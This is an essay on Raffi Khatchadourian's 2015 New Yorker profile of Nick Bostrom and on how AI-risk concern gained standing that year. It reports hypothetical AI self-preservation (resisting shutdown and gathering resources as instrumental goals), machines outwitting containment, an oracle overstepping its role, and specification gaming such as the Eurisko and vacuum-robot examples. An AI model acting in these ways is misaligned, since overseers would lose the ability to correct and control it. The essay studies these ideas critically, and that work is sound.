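# Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention" and the debate about AI risk in 2015

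## The article and the argument it describes

*The Doomsday Invention*, by Raffi Khatchadourian, is a long profile of Nick Bostrom published in the November 23, 2015, issue of The New Yorker. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, had argued that artificial intelligence might one day cause human extinction. His book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and become a bestseller, helped by praise from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Nobody had built one in 2015, and many of the people building AI systems thought his worry was implausible or a distraction. The article covers this disagreement as much as it covers Bostrom himself.

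The article has three parts. "Omens" covers Bostrom's life and his thinking about extinction. "The Machines" gives a short history of AI research and then the book's argument. "Mission Control" describes how the mood among researchers had changed by 2015 and ends in London, where Bostrom spoke at a scientific meeting. The article appeared in The New Yorker's annual Tech Issue with what the design studio Hunter Gatherer describes as the magazine's first interactive illustration.

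Khatchadourian did much of his reporting at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Its two conference rooms are named after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who each helped to prevent a nuclear war. Bostrom was reluctant to let a journalist watch the staff at work, but he eventually allowed Khatchadourian into one session. Half a dozen people were discussing whether a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction. If it could, a merely catastrophic risk might deserve the same attention as an existential one.

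The London meeting, which Khatchadourian neither names nor dates, was "Machine learning", held on May 22, 2015, the first in a conference series on emerging technologies. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2015), the event's web page, lists over 150 delegates and a keynote by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The trade publication Computing reported the same remark by Bostrom that Khatchadourian quotes, about AI as the "portal" to humanity's long-term potential, which confirms the identification. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom avoided talk of existential risk that day, but the Royal Society's summary says Bostrom described that risk in the panel discussion. Wendy Grossman (2015), in *The end*, a column on the meeting, also listed "quite possibly the end of humanity" among the endings Bostrom had raised. Perhaps Bostrom was guarded in the talk and franker on the panel.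 Grossman does support Khatchadourian's broader picture of a hall that was not on Bostrom's side, reporting that no other speaker seemed worried that advanced AIs might prefer to run things to suit themselves.

Bostrom had come to the subject as an enthusiast. His CV lists degrees from Gothenburg and Stockholm in philosophy, mathematics, physics and artificial intelligence. In 1996, as a graduate student in London, he found an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, and the Extropians favoured building superintelligence to do so. A year later Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic. The Oxford institute followed, with money from the futurist James Martin, and Bostrom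 directed it until it closed in 2024. He remained an enthusiast, and told the Royal Society audience that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity.

### Bostrom's argument

The argument starts with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2002 paper. On this view, history is a poor guide to such risks, because nobody survives an extinction to record it and the most worrying dangers are ones that have never occurred on Earth. The argument therefore focuses on new technology. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Over a long enough span, then, life is unlikely to go on as it is, and humanity will either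 become something much greater or perish.

Khatchadourian gives several paragraphs to a supporting argument from astronomy. Our galaxy has about ten billion Earth-like planets, many far older than ours, and Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could colonise all of it in twenty million years. Yet nobody has seen any trace of another civilisation. Some step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable, and Bostrom calls such a step a Great Filter. If the filter lies early, say at the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If explorers found even simple life on Mars, the early steps would look easy, and the filter would more probably lie ahead, perhaps in some technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars is sterile. This passage closes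 the first part of the article, just before the discussion of AI, but AI is a poor candidate for that technology. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers would still exist, and if it kept gathering resources it should be as visible as they would have been.

The argument about AI begins by comparing humans with gorillas. Both are primates, but humans dominate the planet while gorillas are close to annihilation. Human dominance has little to do with strength, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose to do. A machine much more intelligent than people might have similar power over humanity.

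Bostrom draws on the statistician I. J. Good for one account of how such a machine might come about. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The explosion happens only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find, which Good assumed but did not show.

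Besides that loop, Bostrom describes a slow route, in which researchers labour for decades to build a machine as intelligent as a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot. The brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so going from one to the other might be trivial for an engineer. Progress could look gradual and harmless until one step before a machine far more intelligent than any human.

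Bostrom sees no reason to expect a highly intelligent machine to have the good sense about what people want that would make it safe. Human intelligence comes with emotion and social awareness, but a machine could lack both, and Bostrom expects it to be flexible about means and rigid about its final goal. Almost any goal, even a harmless one such as winning a game, is easier to reach with more resources and better technology, and impossible to reach if the machine is switched off. The machine therefore has a reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody asked it to and it bears no one ill will. Bostrom calls these "instrumental goals". His best-known illustration is the paper-clip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paper clips. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), Bostrom devised it to expose the habit of picturing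 such machines as especially clever people.

Khatchadourian's own example is Eurisko, a 1981 program that taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches. It settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and won a national tournament. The next year, under new rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko is a good example of a program pursuing its objective through strategies no decent player would use. It is a weaker example of instrumental goals, since it never tried to gain anything outside the game or resist its programmer. In 2015, the claim that machines would pursue such goals was an inference about machines that did not exist.

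This leads Bostrom to the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. He is not satisfied with locking the machine in, because he imagines systems clever enough to outwit their guards. He is also unsure about an "oracle" that only answers yes or no, because working out the answer might involve goal-seeking processes inside it. Khatchadourian gives a playful example in which an oracle is asked whether a DeLorean can be turned into a time machine, starts testing hypotheses, and has the police impound a DeLorean. At the London meeting, according to the Royal Society's *Machine learning conference report*, Bostrom wanted a field of research devoted to the control problem, in which leading mathematicians and computer scientists from industry and universities would work together.

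The last step in the argument is Bostrom's worry that solving the control problem will take longer than building the AI. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector. Finding an owl egg looks so hard that they put off learning how to tame owls until they have one. The case for starting early depends more on this comparison than on any date. People could wait until the machine was close if control were the quicker job, but if it is slower, they have to start before anyone knows how to build the machine, even if AI is a long way off. Khatchadourian reports several guesses at when human-level AI might arrive, but none at how long the control problem would take to solve. The worry rests on the lack of a coherent solution and on the possibility that breakthroughs will arrive without much warning. When a member of the London audience objected that containing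 such a system was a lost cause, Bostrom answered with some frustration that people either find the problem hopeless or expect it to solve itself, and that both groups have an excuse for doing nothing.

### The expected-value example

Bostrom also argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk would be enormously valuable. Khatchadourian illustrates this with a calculation that assumes a one per cent chance of a future in which trillions of digital minds thrive across the cosmos. By Bostrom's reasoning, as Khatchadourian relates it, lowering an existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives.

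The figures do not produce that result. A billionth of a billionth of one per cent is 10⁻²⁰. With N future lives, the expected gain is

N × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = N × 10⁻²² lives.

For a trillion minds (10¹²), this comes to 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of a life. The stated result, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰ lives and requires an N of 10⁴². Reading "trillions" as the number alive at any one time does not help much, because reaching that total would take about 10³⁰ generations.

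The calculation comes from Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which uses much larger numbers. The paper's cautious estimate, which leaves out space colonisation and digital minds, is 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom multiplies this by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) and correctly gets 10⁸ (100 million) lives. Khatchadourian's version is based on an estimate of 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, most of them lived by minds running on computers.

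| Future lives (N) | Where the number comes from | Expected gain, N × 10⁻²² |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | "Trillions" in the article, taken as one trillion | 10⁻¹⁰ lives |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's cautious estimate | 10⁻⁶ lives |
| 10⁴² | What the stated result requires | 10²⁰ lives |
| 10⁵² | Bostrom's estimate with digital minds | 10³⁰ lives |

Bostrom's published product is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion, which does not weaken his conclusion. Khatchadourian kept the product but replaced the main number used to calculate it with one that readers could picture. He also changed the meaning of the one per cent from the chance that the 10⁵² estimate is right, as in the paper, to the chance that the happy future happens.

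Even if the arithmetic is correct, the result may be a poor guide. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts based on a paper of the same name, David Thorstad argues that such estimates have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. He begins with cumulative risk. Those 10⁵² lives come about only if humanity survives every later danger as well as the present one. At a steady risk of one per cent per century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is about 1 in 23,000, and a thousand centuries is a tiny part of the future Bostrom has in mind. Averting a threat today therefore secures that future only if later risks fall almost to zero. Bostrom himself had illustrated another difficulty in a dialogue that Khatchadourian mentions in passing. An unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a huge return on the contents of his wallet. However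 little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a sum large enough to make handing over the wallet look rational.

If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were even one in a hundred, the people alive now would be reason enough to work on preventing it, without counting future lives. That count matters for Bostrom's stronger claim, which Khatchadourian describes as a belief that Bostrom's work "could dwarf the moral importance of anything else".

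### Two communities

Khatchadourian organises the history around a split between AI researchers and a group of outsiders, mostly transhumanists. The researchers who proposed the founding AI project at Dartmouth in 1955 wanted machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. But programs that did well in the laboratory failed outside it, funding dried up in the first of several "A.I. winters", and researchers turned to separate problems such as vision and speech. Questions about what success would mean came to seem distant, even silly. He says this left room for the outsiders to take them up. He dates their arrival to 2005, when Bostrom's institute opened, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began work in Silicon Valley. The two groups had little to do with each other until 2009, when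 the AI researchers' professional association convened a panel on the subject.

Khatchadourian describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's main founder, without naming him, as a former member of the Extropian discussion group who published "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I." This leaves a real gap in his account of where these ideas came from. Yudkowsky had been making very similar arguments online for some fifteen years, and in 2014 he and Bostrom published a handbook chapter together on the ethics of AI. Khatchadourian says that *Superintelligence* was never meant to be deeply original and that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas. But because the article leaves out Yudkowsky's part, it is hard to tell how far those ideas had already been developed into an argument.

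The split fairly describes who was talking to whom around 2005, but Khatchadourian's own material shows that it is too simple as intellectual history. Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, were both insiders. Turing expected machines to take control eventually, and Wiener doubted that people could manage very intelligent ones. The Dartmouth proposal included machine self-improvement. DeepMind, which Khatchadourian watched present its work in London, was trying to build a general intelligence and had asked for an ethics board when Google bought it.

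### Reception

The article was online about a week before its cover date, and the first notices were short and friendly. The newsletter NextDraft picked it out on November 16 in *Barbied Wire*, and Longform also selected it. Afflictor's *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines* called it "the best profile yet of the philosopher", while describing Bostrom as a rigorous researcher who was "screaming of catastrophes". The physicist Steve Hsu, who knew Bostrom from conferences, praised the piece on his blog Infoproc but added that he had only ever taken futurism as entertainment. Ariel Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended it highly on behalf of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. FLI had an interest in the article because Bostrom sat on its science advisory board and the piece covers a conference FLI had organised. Conn's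 summary leaves out the researchers who told Khatchadourian that the fear of AI was misplaced. Bostrom still links to the piece from his home page, where he labels it "New Yorker profile (old)".

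## How concern about AI gained standing in 2015

Khatchadourian uses two meetings to show how AI researchers' attitudes changed. He writes that the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009 ended with scepticism about "the validity of the whole endeavor". After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". The documents from the two meetings support his account of the change in mood. But the researchers recommended much the same kind of work both times, and the guest lists differed more than the conclusions did.

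### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the 2009 panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar after several months of emails and phone calls. Biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering there in 1975, and Khatchadourian writes that Horvitz picked the place for its symbolic value. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman say that they picked it mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also stress that the two situations were very different, since the biologists had just gained a powerful new technique and had recently halted some of their own research, while AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing.

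One subgroup, led by David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, considered popular fears about the long-term outcome of AI. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely and turning their attention to shorter-term problems. Even so, the panelists agreed that it would be valuable to do more research into how to understand and verify what complex systems do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman add that technical work would probably clarify how likely one was. This is in tension with the advice to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, since some panelists thought nobody had yet defined it properly.

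Khatchadourian overstates the case with the phrase "the whole endeavor." The panelists doubted the radical outcomes, but they wanted further research on several more immediate problems, such as privacy, software that can explain its reasoning, and criminals who might use AI to study their victims. He is right that some of them thought the study took place amid a "perception of urgency" among non-experts.

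McAllester was less comfortable than the report suggests. He told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99 per cent certain of safety for fifty years "feels like hubris to me". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, collects stronger statements. McAllester thought it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also expected early general-purpose AI to be safe, which would let researchers test their ideas on it before dangerous AI arrived. Horvitz and Selman name no individuals in describing the discussion, so readers could not tell from their report that the subgroup's chairman held these views.

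The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) was less alarming than its headline. The researchers it described "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and were more worried about criminals, lost jobs and robots that kill autonomously. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon said that the meeting had changed his thinking, but he most wanted to speak out about the collection of personal data.

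### Why opinion moved

Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, later spoke in Puerto Rico. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for that talk, he recalled that in 2009 the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers".

His main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning that relied on some other component to identify what was in front of the system, but usually no component could. Even Stanley, a celebrated driverless car of 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once machines could recognise objects and speech, researchers could apply the older methods to the real world, and Selman expected the combination to be a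 "game changer".

Much of this came from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but Selman said they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He added that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This showed that leading experts could miss a major change in their own field only a few years ahead, which should have lowered confidence in the 2009 panel's reassurances, though it did not show that an intelligence explosion was coming.

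Selman also cited investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale he described as new to the field. Khatchadourian gives much the same account of deep learning and industry, so the article and the slides agree on why the mood changed.

Selman thought that substantial problems remained. One of his slides has a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but computers of the time lacked the common sense to work that out. He also reported no consensus on what to do about the approach of human-level AI. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban the worst of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which have many ordinary uses. He preferred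 to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor it.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan on January 2–5, 2015. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (FLI, 2015) lists an eleven-member scientific organising committee that included Horvitz and Selman, all three founders of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the conference, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which he co-founded and which helped organise the event. FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Khatchadourian's account of the atmosphere therefore depends on people who were there, chiefly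 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, who told him that someone had suggested putting Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

The programme had four themes: the economic effects of AI, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Khatchadourian describes the meeting as an attempt to make sense of the research's "long-term trajectory", but much of the programme was about nearer-term issues. One session was about jobs. Another raised the problem that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in America, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths rather than thanks for the lives saved.

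The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" filled the three hours before the Sunday banquet. The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. The panelists included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the idea of the singularity. The organisers asked them what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely, and whether "friendly AI" was possible. Khatchadourian quotes Tegmark, who called it "Nick's session", but does not mention that Musk was there. As a result, when he later brings in Musk's $10 million for safety research, it reads like a gift from someone outside the discussion.

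Some established researchers in San Juan agreed with much of Bostrom's view. Alexander quotes a talk there by Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, who saw a "significant chance" of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes and said that such systems "will not be under our control". Sutton added that people who made superintelligent slaves would have superintelligent adversaries.

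But the two meetings are hard to compare, because different people attended them. AAAI drew its panel from its own profession, while FLI brought researchers together with the people who had been warning them. The group photograph from San Juan shows at least ten people from Bostrom's institute and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Only five of the nineteen people who met at Asilomar are in it, and McAllester is not among them. The invitations would explain part of the friendlier reception in 2015. Selman's testimony is better evidence that people had changed their minds. Russell supports it in remarks that Alexander quotes, describing senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public but were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. Russell was already convinced, so his impression deserves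 a little less weight than Selman's.

### The open letter

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) has the full text, dated January 11, 2015, less than a week after the conference ended, with "over 70" signatories. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows a publication date of October 28, 2015, which is more than nine months too late, probably because the website changed.

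The number of signatures grew quickly. The editor of AAAI's magazine, which reprinted the letter in its Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), counted nearly 7,000 by press time. FLI's page now has "over 8,000" in its text and 11,251 on its counter. These totals are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, since the editor found filmmakers, health-care professionals and futurists among the signatories. The early names matter more, because they include at least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, among them both chairmen.

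The letter they signed was mild. It begins with the successes of AI and the hope that it might help to end disease and poverty. It then recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk", and the nearest equivalent is "potential pitfalls". It also cites the 2009 panel as an earlier effort of the same kind.

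A researcher could therefore sign without accepting Bostrom's argument, as Horvitz did. He had helped to organise the conference and was among the first to sign. Later that month, in a video quoted in HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat*, he said of the worry that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The signatures show that leading researchers considered safety research worthwhile, but not how many of them feared a catastrophe.

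The attached list of research topics is much franker. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, divide the technical work into four areas:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted.
- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
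- Control means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The robot meets its specification, but its designer should have specified a clean floor.

For the long term, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark consider machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They do not claim that such machines are likely, but argue that a "merely non-negligible" probability is enough to justify a modest investment, just as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. This argument does not rely on Bostrom's enormous estimates of future lives. They adopt his point about instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, and propose research on "corrigible" systems,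 which would not resist correction. They mention superintelligence and the intelligence explosion by name but not extinction, though they quote a passage from a Stanford project about whether superintelligent systems could "threaten humanity".

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also quote the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the words in which Horvitz and Selman extended that scepticism to large-scale loss of control. They leave out the advice to reassure the public too. They call their document a "natural continuation" of earlier efforts such as the panel's. That is fair for research on verifying what systems do, but the panel had been more doubtful about loss of control than a reader of the 2015 document would gather.

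Headlines that January presented only two camps, frightened billionaires and calm researchers. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015", and HuffPost UK set him against Horvitz. The answer from Gates that prompted this coverage, quoted in The Robot Report, was fairly measured. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive "if we manage it well", and that they would become a concern a few decades later. He did say he could not understand why some people were not concerned, and he was blunter in China that spring. Khatchadourian reports that he asked there, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" The division into two camps also did not account for the letter, which people on both sides of the argument had signed.

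### Musk's money

Musk had used much more dramatic language than the letter did. In 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Later that year he said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". The Week's *Bill Gates* quotes this remark along with Musk's suggestion of national or international regulation.

Musk pledged $10 million on January 15, 2015, four days after the letter. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them. His summary of the letter was fair, but he had given his own warnings before the researchers wrote it, had spoken at the conference that produced it, and had signed it himself, so he was not simply following the experts' lead. The researchers' signatures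 gave his concern a respectability it had lacked when he talked about demons.

The sum was very large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute, FHI, at about $1 million each, so Musk had promised enough to run both for five years. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023), a critical history, describes how AI safety grew from "a hobbyist interest of a few small communities" into a well-resourced and influential movement. The 2015 grants were an early step in that growth because they paid mainstream academics to work on the subject.

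FLI asked for proposals soon after the pledge, received nearly 300 and announced 37 grants on July 1. The fullest account is *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by Open Philanthropy, which joined the programme partway through as a funder. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, payable at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's reviewers, with help from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, decided that good proposals would go unfunded, and the organisation added $1,186,000. The awards came to nearly $7 million, so Musk's share was at most about $5.8 million. Vanian's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015) wrongly counts the whole amount as part of Musk's $10 million. The rest of the pledge was for later grants. All these figures are commitments, so they do not show how much of the $10 million Musk eventually paid.

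Most of the projects Vanian describes are practical, though he opens with fears of disaster and "calamities". One team would study who is liable when a robot causes harm, and another would work on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Other grants went to research on the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and how machines might learn what people want by watching them. A MIRI project dealt directly with superintelligent systems. Deep learning, the technique that had done much to change researchers' minds, was somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were part of the reason, since FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn.

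The round was the field's first formal grants competition and paid for a new research centre. Open Philanthropy planned to follow the projects' publications but did not expect to judge their success with confidence, because the main benefit it hoped for was the field's long-term growth. It acknowledged that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety.

Khatchadourian writes that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was about to receive $1.5 million from Elon Musk for a unit that would craft social policies. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as a joint award of £1 million, worth about $1.5 million at the time, to FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute, and it funded technical research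 as well as policy. Khatchadourian gives the full sum but leaves out CSER and Open Philanthropy.

It was also the largest grant in the programme, and FHI had close ties to the people awarding it. Khatchadourian notes that the institute was helping to evaluate proposals. Open Philanthropy adds that Daniel Dewey, an FHI research fellow who helped draft the research priorities, was "highly involved" in running the competition. Open Philanthropy staff attended the final review meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring the existing AI safety groups. But they disclosed their own ties to FHI, so they were not independent observers. In a field this small, it would have been hard to find qualified reviewers who did not know the applicants.

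FHI grew after 2015. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

On December 11, 2015, less than three weeks after the article's cover date, Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, as its co-chairs. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, who had been in San Juan and had signed the letter while working at Google. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed another FLI letter, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

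## The sceptics and AI builders the article quotes

Khatchadourian writes that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". That is true of most of the sceptics he quotes. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Andrew Ng was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. But Khatchadourian's remark describes the sceptics, not people who work in AI in general. Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton also worked in AI, and each saw some danger in it.

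The sceptics and those worried about AI risk had also sat on the same panel and signed the same letter. The table combines the panel members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* with prominent signatories of the 2015 open letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*.

| | Post in 2015 | 2009 panel | Prominent signatory of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
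| Oren Etzioni | Allen Institute for AI | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | Baidu | Yes | Not listed |
| Tom Mitchell | Carnegie Mellon | Yes | Yes |
| Edward Feigenbaum | Stanford (emeritus) | No | Not listed |
| Jaron Lanier | Microsoft | No | Not listed |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google and Toronto | No | Yes |

Thousands of people signed the letter, but the list of prominent signatories has fewer than a hundred names, so Ng, Feigenbaum and Lanier may also have signed. Five of the thirteen speakers at the Royal Society meeting, including Bostrom, are on the list, although Khatchadourian describes the audience there as "not necessarily Bostrom's people". The letter was mild enough that Etzioni, like Horvitz, could sign it and still dismiss the fear of intelligent machines.

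The idea that only outsiders worried about AI was still around two years later. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) quotes Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law, who wrote that predictions of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, with "no formal training in the field". But Bostrom had studied AI at university, and Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook.

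### Intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni made his case in the online magazine Backchannel on December 9, 2014. His main complaint, in the excerpts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He saw AI as a tool, like a calculator, which never starts a calculation of its own. He added that the programs of the day could not pass a fourth-grade science test, and that unjustified fear might hold back life-saving advances.

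A longer extract, *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), gives more of Etzioni's argument. Some programs, such as computer viruses, act on their own but are not intelligent. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, was good at one narrow task and had "zero autonomy". Etzioni also uses the phrase "Frankenstein Complex", which he took from Isaac Asimov's robot novels. Khatchadourian says Etzioni used it "last summer", so either Etzioni repeated it in 2015 or the article misdates it by several months.

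This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and decides that it hates people. It works less well against Bostrom, because people give his paper-clip maximizer its goal, and the trouble comes from its freedom in pursuing that goal. Etzioni was also describing the products of 2014, and nothing prevented companies from building systems that were both intelligent and autonomous. DeepMind already had a program that learned to play Atari games when its only instruction was to improve its score.

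Etzioni also wrote that "full artificial intelligence" within twenty-five years was far less likely than an asteroid striking the Earth and annihilating humanity. Asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in a given twenty-five years is about one in four million. Nobody had grounds for that much confidence about AI, and Etzioni probably did not mean it literally. He was much more careful when Khatchadourian asked him whether the sceptics might be wrong. "I am not going to rule it out", he said, and he agreed that the field would one day have to confront profound philosophical questions. He had explored them decades earlier in a short paper, probably one he wrote with Daniel Weld in 1994 on how to stop software agents from doing harm, and had decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He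 thought that much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about time scale. He said that no responsible person expected anything like real AI within five or ten years, but that most computer scientists saw no reason why it should not happen in a million.

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni said what would change his mind about timing. He named some "canaries", including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, whose arrival would signal that human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people should worry well before these signs appear if general AI would follow soon after them. That October, Etzioni was still discussing what the real signs would be in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). In 2024 he launched TrueMedia, a nonprofit that detected political deepfakes, which fits the priorities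 he had in 2015.

### Too early to work on

Feigenbaum gets one sentence in the article, in which he calls the whole discussion ridiculously premature and says that AI is "eons away". Khatchadourian gives no reasons for this view, but Feigenbaum's career suggests one. Expert systems set off a commercial boom in the 1980s that ended in another AI winter. Someone who had lived through that had good reason to distrust excitement about the next method, but it doesn't follow that AI was eons away.

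The unnamed researcher who compares the worry to overpopulation on Mars is Ng. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he says he does not "work on" stopping AI from becoming evil, any more than he works on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Khatchadourian's version has "worry about" instead of "work on". The difference matters because Ng granted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He argued that nobody could do anything useful about it yet, since nobody knew what such a system would look like.

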